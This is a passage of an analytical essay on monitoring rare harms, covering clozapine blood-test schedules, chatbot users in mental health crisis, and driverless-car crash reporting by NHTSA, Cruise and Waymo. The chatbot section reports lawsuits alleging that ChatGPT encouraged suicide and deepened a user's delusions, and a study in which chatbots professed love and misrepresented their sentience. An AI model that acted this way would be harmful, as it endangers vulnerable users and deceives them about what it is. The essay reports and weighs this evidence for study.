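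Only 686 patients were still in their first course after eight years, so the apparent rise between years five and eight probably reflects a handful of cases. The results were also interim, and veterans are mostly men with many other illnesses. Still, even one case per 1,000 patient-years is well above the 0.2 to 0.4 that Novartis had reported after two years.

The lowest estimate of late risk comes from Japan. Trott and colleagues analysed 764,180 blood tests from all 8,263 people who took clozapine there between July 2009 and January 2020. Severe neutropenia occurred in 84 patients (1.0%), with only two severe cases in 11,361 patient-years after the second year. With so few cases, the true late rate could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.64 per 1,000 patient-years, but even the top of that range is below the veterans' figure for years one to five.

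Japanese patients had blood tests every two weeks for as long as they took the drug, so testing may have kept the number of severe cases down. After the second year, about 18 patients had a count below 1,000, and most of them never fell below 500. If all 18 would have become severe cases without testing, which is unlikely, the rate would have been 1.6 per 1,000, close to the veterans' rate. Tests every two weeks give advance warning of about 40% of rapid collapses, according to the earlier estimate from the London episodes. If the two severe cases were the 60% that such tests miss, the tests caught only one or two others, and the late risk without testing would have been about 0.3 per 1,000.

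Age may explain some of the remaining gap. Trott and colleagues found that the risk of a count below 1,000 rose by 5% with each year of age at the start of treatment. At that rate, a patient who starts at 60 would have about 2.7 times the risk of one who starts at 40. Each additional 50 mg in the daily dose at two weeks was also associated with a 22% higher risk, which suggests that doctors may be able to prevent some cases by raising the dose more slowly.

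All four groups agree that the risk falls steeply, and registry data from Britain and Chile show the same decline. The groups disagree about whether it falls to a few tenths of a case per 1,000 patient-years or stays at about one. Whether either rate is "negligible" depends on how much monitoring it takes to find a case.

### The price of a late test

A patient on monthly tests has 12 a year. At the veterans' rate of one severe case per 1,000 patient-years, the number of tests for each case that occurs is

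12 ÷ 0.001 = 12,000

At the Japanese rate, there are about 68,000 tests for each case, including cases that no test warns of. The London episodes suggest that tests four weeks apart catch a falling count in about 20% of cases under the British stopping threshold and 10% under the American one. At the veterans' rate, one advance warning would therefore take 60,000 to 120,000 monthly tests. A monthly test may also find a count that has already collapsed, so the number of tests per useful result is probably somewhat lower.

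Most of the low results these tests find are harmless. After the second year in Japan, mild falls (1,000 to 1,500) were more than 20 times as frequent as severe cases. In countries where a mild fall means stopping clozapine, the relapses caused by late testing could easily outnumber the infections it prevents. *Identifying clinically relevant agranulocytosis* (2024), a study of patients on the British barred list, similarly criticises the stopping thresholds for causing many unnecessary withdrawals.

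Reducing late tests looks reasonable on these numbers, but the same calculation supports keeping the early ones. At the veterans' rate for the first three months, there is one case for about every 5,400 weekly tests, and a weekly test is much more likely than a monthly one to catch the fall in blood count in time.

### What happened under looser rules

The standard British schedule, still in place in 2025, was a blood test every week for 18 weeks, every two weeks for the rest of the first year and every four weeks after that. The pandemic led some clinics to move long-term patients to a test every 12 weeks from March 2020. *The Safety of 12‐Weekly Monitoring of Neutrophil Count in Long‐Term Clozapine Patients* (Taylor, Gee and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,025 of these patients, followed until August 2024 for a total of 3,366 patient-years. None had a recorded case of severe neutropenia,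 though nine had a red result.

Finding no cases in 3,366 patient-years is only somewhat reassuring. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9 per 1,000 patient-years, close to the veterans' figure. Based on earlier data, the researchers expected 1.04 to 1.75 cases. Even if the risk had been as expected, there was a 17% to 35% chance of seeing none.

The patients were also at low risk. They had taken clozapine for an average of ten years, and clinics were supposed to choose only people with no history of neutropenia who had taken the drug reliably for the past year. The study had no comparison group on monthly tests. Either group would have had few cases, which the researchers overlook when they argue that a comparison group would have added little because there were no cases.

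The study was too small to detect a change in deaths, the outcome that matters most. If severe neutropenia occurs in 0.31 to 0.52 patients per 1,000 a year, the range used in the study, and kills 5% to 20% of those who develop it, the expected number of deaths among these patients is at most 0.35. A study would need roughly 30,000 to 190,000 patient-years for the expected number to reach three.

Forty-two patients died during the study, and the researchers attribute none of the deaths to neutropenia. They say they can be certain that fewer tests did not cause them to miss cases, because a collapse in neutrophils leads to fever and severe infection. But the data can't exclude a missed case, since 22 of the deaths involved respiratory disease and nine had an unknown cause. With tests 12 weeks apart, a patient could have a normal count, lose their neutrophils and die of pneumonia before the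 next test. There is no particular reason to suspect this happened, because pneumonia is common enough in patients on clozapine to explain the respiratory deaths without neutropenia.

The researchers go further than recommending a test every 12 weeks. They would end routine tests for long-term patients and teach them to get a blood test promptly whenever they develop a fever. They consider monthly and 12-weekly tests similarly inadequate because neutrophils can collapse within two weeks. A fever-triggered test happens when a patient is most likely to need it, but an infection may already have begun. It also depends on an unwell person, sometimes isolated or psychotic, recognising the fever and getting to a clinic.

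Other evidence on longer intervals is similar. The same paper describes a Canadian study of 621 patients whose clinics went from testing every four weeks to every eight. The odds of detecting an abnormal result did not change significantly, though the confidence interval ran from 42% lower to 41% higher. In an earlier analysis of some of the British patients, the median number of hospital admissions was zero before and after the change.

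Some European countries relaxed monitoring long before the pandemic. The official European schedule required weekly tests for 18 weeks and then monthly tests for life. Since the Netherlands Clozapine Collaboration Group was set up in 2006, its recommendations have let a doctor and a well-informed patient agree on fewer tests after the first 18 weeks. Iceland allows something similar after six months. The Dutch approach keeps the strict schedule for the period when most cases occur, then leaves the long-term decision to the patient, who bears both the risk and the burden. In January 2025, the European experts asked for less frequent tests after 12 and 24 months and for lower stopping thresholds. The European Medicines Agency has since reduced testing after the first year.

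Until 2021, Japan required weekly tests for the first 26 weeks and one every two weeks after that. It now follows the same schedule as the United States, so a patient past the first year has 13 tests a year instead of about 26. Trott and colleagues analysed data only up to January 2020, so the data support the decision but cannot show its effects.

### The United States since June 2025

No figures appear to have been published yet on how US prescribing, blood testing or deaths have changed since the REMS ended. Changes in prescribing and testing should show up first, in insurance claims. Testing in the first six months of treatment deserves the closest attention, because it already fell short of the schedule under the REMS.

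Extra deaths would be much harder to see. Suppose every US patient had passed the first year of treatment and doctors stopped testing all of them. At the veterans' rate, about 150 of the 148,000 patients would develop severe neutropenia each year. If 5% to 20% of those cases were fatal, between 7 and 30 patients would die. At the pooled death rate from Vermeulen and colleagues, about 1,100 US clozapine patients die each year from all causes. The neutropenia deaths would be 1% to 3% of that total, and some of them would have happened even with monthly tests.

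Wider access could offset losses on that scale. If death rates would be 20% higher without clozapine, each additional 1,000 patients on the drug would mean about 1.5 fewer deaths a year. Offsetting 7 to 30 deaths would take 5,000 to 20,000 more patients, an increase of 3% to 14%. Use grew by about 14% between 2020 and 2023.

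## Chatbots and users in a mental health crisis

Of all AI systems, chatbots are the most like a drug with a rare side effect. Most people use them without trouble, but a few have developed delusions or killed themselves after long conversations. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The company can estimate how many of them show signs of a crisis, but not how many of those would have been well without ChatGPT.

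### How many users show signs of a crisis

At first OpenAI was not looking. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or distress. In October 2025 the company published estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The right-hand column below applies those shares to one billion weekly users:

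| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, if the share still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs) | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved.

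These figures count users who may be ill, and they could be the same for a chatbot that harmed nobody. The US estimates of treatment-resistant schizophrenia imply that about 1% of Americans have some form of schizophrenia, many times the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Roughly 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, which for a billion people is about 90,000 a year, or 1,700 a week. Even if all 1,700 had told ChatGPT of their plans that week, they would be only about 1 in 900 of the users with explicit signs.

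### Ill on arrival or harmed by the product

Most of the publicly known cases come from lawsuits. In late 2024 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued Character AI, which makes companion chatbots (designed to simulate a human relationship). In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his death. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a California court had joined several cases about ChatGPT and mental health in a single proceeding by February 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect more.

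New cases since then include one from a Canadian mother who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to kill herself (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Several US states have also subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

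Lawsuits are a form of incident reporting and, like other incident reports, can't show how often harm occurs. They also come from people who believe the product was to blame, and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts come out in court.

A user can arrive already ill and still be harmed by the chatbot, as one of the suits illustrates. The plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* already had bipolar disorder and intense delusions when he described them to ChatGPT. He alleges that it drove him deeper into the delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he is right, the size of the harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the chatbot.

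Studies of people who report harm have the same difficulty. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Of the 185 accounts, 102 involved delusions and four described a suicide. Only 32% mentioned earlier mental illness, and 6% earlier psychosis. The true proportions may be higher, because some respondents may not have mentioned an earlier illness or known of one. Many people also have a first episode of psychosis with no previous diagnosis, whether or not they use a chatbot.

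*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses better material, the conversations themselves. Every participant's chatbot had professed romantic love or strong friendship, and every one had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. By the researchers' own account, their sample of people who said they had been harmed is not representative. To find out whether such replies are dangerous, they would need logs from similar users who came to no harm. If those users got the same replies about as often, the replies would not explain who fell ill.

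To measure harm, researchers should compare a chatbot's users with people of the same age, diagnosis and recent state of health who do not use it or who use a different one. The Boston researchers compared clozapine with olanzapine in this way. Comparing heavy users with light users would be misleading, because mania makes people sleep less and may itself lead to long nights of conversation.

A company could do better by releasing a safer version to a random half of its users first and comparing hospital admissions and deaths. This would measure the difference between two versions rather than the effect of chatbots as such, but it would remove the problem of who chooses to use them. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between yearly rates r₁ and r₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

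n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

users followed for a year. If one version doubled the suicide rate from 9 to 18 per 100,000, 260,000 users per group would be enough. An increase of 10% would take about 18 million. ChatGPT has enough users for either study. The hard part is finding out who died.

### Screening conversations

The closest equivalent to a blood test is software that scans conversations and flags those that suggest a crisis. OpenAI compares this screening to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

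As an illustration with assumed figures, take a million conversations, of which 100 involve a user in real danger. Suppose the software flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 9% of the alarms are real. The first three rows below apply the same imaginary software at different frequencies, and the last gives the clozapine count for comparison:

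| Test | Real cases per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Cases as common as suicidal signs in ChatGPT messages | 500 | 475 | 1,000 | 32% |
| Cases as common as severe neutropenia on clozapine | 9,000 | 8,550 | 991 | 90% |
| Clozapine: any count of 1,500 or lower | 9,000 | 9,000 | 29,000 | 24% |

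The imaginary software is far more accurate than the blood count, which raises a false alarm for about 2.9% of the clozapine users who never develop severe neutropenia. But a smaller share of the software's alarms are real, because the cases in the illustration are 90 times rarer than severe neutropenia is among clozapine users.

The clozapine row covers a patient's whole treatment, while each alarm in the illustration comes from a single conversation. If each harmless conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, someone who has one a day has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, false alarms would probably be concentrated in a smaller group, such as novelists, nurses and people who joke about death.

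Real software may also do worse than this, because there is no agreed definition of a crisis. Any clinician would call a neutrophil count of 400 low, but OpenAI's clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply to a troubled user was acceptable. Judging whether the user is in danger is a different task, but probably no easier.

Human review of the alarms would remove many false ones. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the true alarms in the illustration and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 86 true and 50 false alarms would remain. However, strangers would read about 1,000 conversations from users who were in no danger.

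Testers can also examine the chatbot instead of the user. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes responded poorly in less clear cases, such as fiction and role-play about suicide. Testers can run such simulations before release without violating anyone's privacy. However, the simulations only measure how a model replies to simulated users, not what happens to real ones.

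### What follows an alarm

The mildest response is to suggest a crisis line, and a false alarm then does little more than irritate the user. OpenAI also redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models. More recently, it began carrying warning signs from one conversation into the next in short "safety summaries". In OpenAI's own tests, these improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, which could affect how the chatbot treats those users in later conversations.

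Involving another person is a bigger step. In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company describes an optional feature for adults:

1. The user names an adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the case, with a target of under an hour.
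4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, with no details of the conversation.

Spending five minutes on each of the 1.5 million weekly users who show explicit suicidal signs would take reviewers 125,000 hours a week, or about 3,100 full-time staff. OpenAI needs far fewer because it reviews only the more serious cases and only some users have named a contact. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

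Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers created more than a dozen new linked accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour, but no alert came. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That explains some of the failures, but the testers say they had linked other accounts for longer.

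Two older accounts each produced two alerts, after the testers had sent hundreds of prompts over several weeks. On the first account, the alerts came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. On the second, both arrived within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of a message. The results fit that explanation, but two accounts are too few to establish it, and OpenAI may have changed the system between the two tests. The four alerts for nearly 800 prompts that warranted help are not equivalent to a 0.5% detection rate, because one alert could reasonably cover many prompts from the same child. The testers did not measure false alarms, which would matter just as much to a family receiving them.

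### The five questions

1. Is there an early sign? For suicide there sometimes is, because some users state their intentions outright. Others never mention them to a chatbot. Delusions are harder to detect. One candidate sign is a chatbot that endorses a false belief, but in the survey of 185 accounts this appeared in only 50 of the 102 cases with delusions. Respondents may have left it out of the others, which only the full conversations could show.

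2. Does it leave time to act? A delusion that builds over weeks probably does. Respondents to the survey had used chatbots for a median of 12 months, although only 64 gave a figure and the harm may have started at any point. A suicidal crisis can come to a head within one conversation, and then even a one-hour review may be too slow. The chatbot's own reply is the only response that is always fast enough.

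3. Can use be stopped, and does stopping help? A company can suspend an account at once, but the user can open another or switch to a different chatbot. OpenAI treats the two kinds of danger differently. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, staff may ban users who plan to hurt others, while the chatbot directs suicidal users to professional help. That seems the better default, because someone in despair could experience a ban as another rejection, and the company would lose its chance to respond. A footnote in a Brookings Institution policy brief cites a study of students who used the companion chatbot Replika, in which 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Self-reports of this kind are weak evidence of a benefit, but they are a reason to test the effect of bans before requiring them. A company also has an option that clozapine doctors lack, since it can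 change how the chatbot behaves without taking it away.

4. Are all users counted, and are their outcomes known? OpenAI can count its accounts, though one person may have several. It does not routinely learn what happens to the people behind them. When an account goes quiet, its owner may have recovered, moved to a competitor or died. Even the US clozapine registry, whose staff could contact prescribers, obtained hardly any outcomes in its last years. Stanford HAI (2025), in comments to the FDA from researchers at three universities, adds that mental health outcomes are difficult to measure in any case. Depression scores rely on what patients report, and social and cultural factors strongly affect hospital admissions and suicides.

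5. What benefit does the monitoring cost? The main cost is privacy. Software can scan a conversation without any person seeing it, but each alarm that goes to human review exposes someone's most private thoughts to a stranger. Staff already read some conversations for commercial reasons. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. If users expect strangers to read what they write, some will stop mentioning suicide, and they will lose whatever support they were getting while the software loses its early sign. The number affected could be large, as 24% of 2,000 US adults in a survey that Stanford HAI cites had used such models for their mental health.

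### What is compulsory now

California and New York require providers of companion chatbots to flag conversations about suicide or self-harm, according to the Brookings policy brief *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026). California also requires providers to offer users sources of help and remind them to take breaks. New York requires regular reminders that the companion is a computer program. In March 2026, Washington State prohibited certain manipulative features that keep people talking.

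California's law, SB 243, comes closest to a monitoring scheme. It requires companies to report annually on their suicide protocols, with related statistics, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Stanford HAI calls this a step in the right direction but wants the reports standardised and open to researchers.

Standardisation matters because the number of alarms depends on the software as well as the users. In the earlier illustration, a company that raised its detection rate from 50% to 95% would report nearly twice as many true alarms with no change in its users. A careless company could look safest by detecting almost nothing. To compare companies, the state would need each one's number of users, its definition of a crisis and an independent check of how many cases its software misses. Even then, the reports would count alarms rather than deaths or recoveries, and they would not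 give the state a gate or a registry.

Bernstein lists other bills that would go further by freezing dangerous conversations (Illinois), notifying the authorities (Virginia) or notifying a parent (the federal CHAT Act). False alarms matter much more for these measures than for a crisis line. If the software in the illustration reported every alarm to the police, officers would have about ten unnecessary cases for each real one.

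### Two proposals for stricter rules

The American Medical Association (AMA) has asked Congress to require all chatbots to reliably identify suicidal thoughts and the risk of self-harm, and to refer users immediately to a crisis line or further care. According to Henry in *AI chatbots and mental health*, the AMA also wants to ban chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness, restrict advertising, and limit how much sensitive information companies collect and keep.

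A chatbot can recognise a crisis and suggest a crisis line without anyone storing the conversation, so the AMA's demands for detection and privacy conflict less than they seem to. But limits on storage would make it harder to investigate a death or study which replies do harm, and lawmakers would have to decide whether researchers get an exception. The ban on diagnosis and treatment is debatable. The AMA acknowledges that many patients struggle to find or afford care and that well-designed tools could help, and a strict ban might rule out some of that help.

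In a brief for Brookings, Gaia Bernstein proposes regulating companion chatbots more like medicines. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product has working safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, it would have to report harms and changes in how people use the product, and a regulator could order a recall. Bernstein argues that mandatory recalls would rarely be necessary, because the threat alone makes companies act, as it does with cars. A recall could also be a software update that removes a harmful feature from every user's chatbot at once.

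Approval before launch would catch common failures, such as a chatbot that readily encourages self-harm. Like drug trials, it would miss rarer ones because too few people take part, and the company might replace the model before a large enough trial ended. Showing that a product does not displace human relationships could take years. Bernstein recognises that approval is not enough and proposes monitoring for as long as a product is in use.

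Bernstein also argues that existing bills to keep children off companion chatbots amount to recalls, since a company could bring back a redesigned product. Critics object that children will get around any age limit, but Bernstein replies that the law need only make exclusion the default, not stop every child. Companies may find even that difficult. In Common Sense Media's tests, accounts registered as adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

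Recalls can also hurt users. Bernstein notes that some adults in intimate relationships with a companion chatbot were greatly distressed when an update changed its personality, and uses this to argue for acting before more people become attached. Their distress is equally a reason to make changes gradually for people who are already attached, just as doctors avoid stopping clozapine abruptly when they can.

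Bernstein answers the objection that monitoring would be burdensome by saying that companies already collect the necessary data and only need to be made to share it. They do have data on hours of use, and probably on what people talk about, but hospital admissions and suicides are in medical and death records that chatbot companies do not hold. A reporting duty could show how many users seemed to be in crisis, but to find out how many the product had harmed, a regulator would have to link accounts to those records, which means identifying the users.

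## Driverless cars and compulsory crash reports

The operator of a driverless car usually learns of a crash within seconds because the car's sensors record it, whereas a chatbot company rarely learns what happened to a user who came to harm. California has required companies testing driverless cars to report crashes since 2014. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, introduced a national requirement through a standing order. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers.

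### What companies must report

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers the more capable driver assistance systems ("Level 2"), which steer, brake and accelerate but require a human to stay fully engaged.

NHTSA's current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers a crash if it happened on a public road and the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore can't avoid reporting just because the system handed control back to the driver at the last moment. A car can count as involved without touching anything if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. The duty to report begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

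Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

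These rules are looser than the original ones:

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | 24 hours | 5 days |
| Driver assistance: car towed, but no death, hospital visit, airbag or vulnerable road user | Report | No report |
| Automated driving: minor crash | Report any contact that caused damage | Report damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

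NHTSA said the changes kept the safety benefits of reporting while "reducing unnecessary burdens". For automated driving, the evidence mostly supports this. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined the reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024. There were 1,692 records, including duplicates and updates, covering 977 incidents. After removing incidents that happened on private property, had a human driving or were not really crashes, the researchers judged 78% of the remaining 736 too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. The new threshold removes many of these but keeps small crashes in which the automated car ran into something, which are the most likely to reveal a fault in its driving.

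The case for the change is weaker for driver assistance, which is in far more cars. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected to the loss of tow-away crash reports and said NHTSA should have tackled underreporting instead. A carmaker has to report only the crashes it hears about, so one whose cars send back little data may have few to report.

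Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* recounts speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order. Instead, the amended order runs for three years, until April 2028. Consumer Reports (2026) and the carmakers' association, Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), responded in May 2026 to NHTSA's consultation on extending and modifying the data collection.

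### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, which Teoh and colleagues say probably injured her further.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA promptly, but its first written reports left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had played the full video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped driverless operations everywhere.

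In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted submitting a false report. The fines total about $2.1 million, which is little for a company of that size. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

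The order ensured that NHTSA heard of the crash quickly and gave it grounds to punish the omission, but it could not ensure that the report was complete. The omission came to light because there was other evidence, including a video and an injured woman in hospital. Many crashes leave less evidence, and the company's account may often be the only official one. Of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought a reasonable person would definitely report to the police, only 68% had any police involvement noted in the federal data, compared with 16% of those they considered too minor to report.

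Outside researchers see even less. Companies redacted at least part of nearly every written crash description, and blacked out some entirely. The current order still lets a company claim that parts of the description are confidential, but the company has to mark the specific words and justify the claim.

### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo runs the largest US robotaxi service. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 82%. It calculates a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death, with about 3 instead of 58.

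Waymo built this comparison itself, using a method that its researchers published as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. It works like this:

1. The numerator for Waymo is every injury crash it reported under NHTSA's order, whoever was at fault. The denominator is its own mileage.
2. For human drivers, Waymo takes police-reported crashes and miles driven from the same counties, leaving out freeways.
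3. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates never reach the police.
4. It gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its cars drive most, because dense city centres have more crashes.

Waymo's injury crash rate would still be well below the human rate without the third step. If the adjustment divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, undoing it lowers the human rate from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to 2.56. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 74% lower than that.

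Teoh and colleagues tested the result in a different way. They did not adjust for unreported human crashes. Instead, they counted only those Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. On this basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The two analyses give almost the same reduction in injury crashes, although their rates differ:

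| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

Waymo's analysis includes slight and merely alleged injuries, which raises both rates. Each row treats the two kinds of driver roughly alike, but mixing the rows would give anything from a 55% to a 93% reduction. The two estimates of the human rate differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the fourth step, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs. Waymo publishes the data needed to check its weighting.

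Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because airbags inflate in them too, and crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent in Waymo's data. Other drivers seem to cause many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo was at fault, it had nearly always been too cautious.

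The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong. It doesn't extend to freeways, which both analyses exclude, or to other companies. NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, but without Cruise's mileage they couldn't tell whether the rate was high or low. They recommend requiring companies to report mileage every month, by location.

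### Too few miles to judge deaths

Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven. If the rate is 1.2, Waymo would need, by the rule of three, 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. It has driven more than that, but not without a death. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash has to count because the figures for human drivers also include crashes in which a car was hit while waiting at a light.

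The rule of three extends to cases where the count is not zero. If m is the expected number of fatal crashes, the chance of seeing at most one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is about 4.74. Dividing by the miles driven gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 |
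|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 250 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 646 million |

With even one fatal crash, Waymo has not shown that its rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles. However, that benchmark is the wrong one, because it counts deaths on all roads, whereas the Waymo figure counts cars involved in fatal crashes on city streets. Teoh and colleagues collected data that allow a fairer comparison. Excluding freeways, human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes.

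One fatal crash instead of six would be a statistically significant difference, but two would fall just short. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category and says it has driven too few miles for a statistical test. The record makes it unlikely that its cars are much deadlier than human drivers. The low number of serious injuries suggests that they are safer, though the deaths alone do not yet prove it.

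Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. If a new version were more dangerous than the old ones, hundreds of millions of earlier miles would hide the change for some time.

### Recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. In May 2026 it paused those rides and recalled its software because the cars had trouble detecting construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company's June report to NHTSA described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

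The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

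A December 2025 recall over cars passing stopped school buses also fell short. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports further incidents after the recall.

The freeway incidents would not have appeared in NHTSA's crash reports, because they involved no collisions. The order does not stop NHTSA from using other information, and Waymo had to describe the earlier incursions in its recall filing. But a regulator relying on crash reports alone would have had to wait until a car hit a construction worker. California acted on a near miss, which is closer to stopping clozapine when a patient's blood count falls.

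### The five questions

1. Is there an early sign? For the fleet there often is. A car that enters a closed work zone without hitting anyone reveals a fault that other cars running the same software probably share. Nobody knows how reliable such signs are, because companies do not have to publish near misses or say how many work zones their cars passed safely.

2. Does it leave time to act? Not in the crash itself, where only the car can react fast enough. A fault in the fleet can leave months. Waymo's freeway incursions began by May at the latest, and the known ones had injured nobody by mid-November. A five-day reporting deadline is short enough for a fault like that, but a faulty update could cause several crashes within five days.

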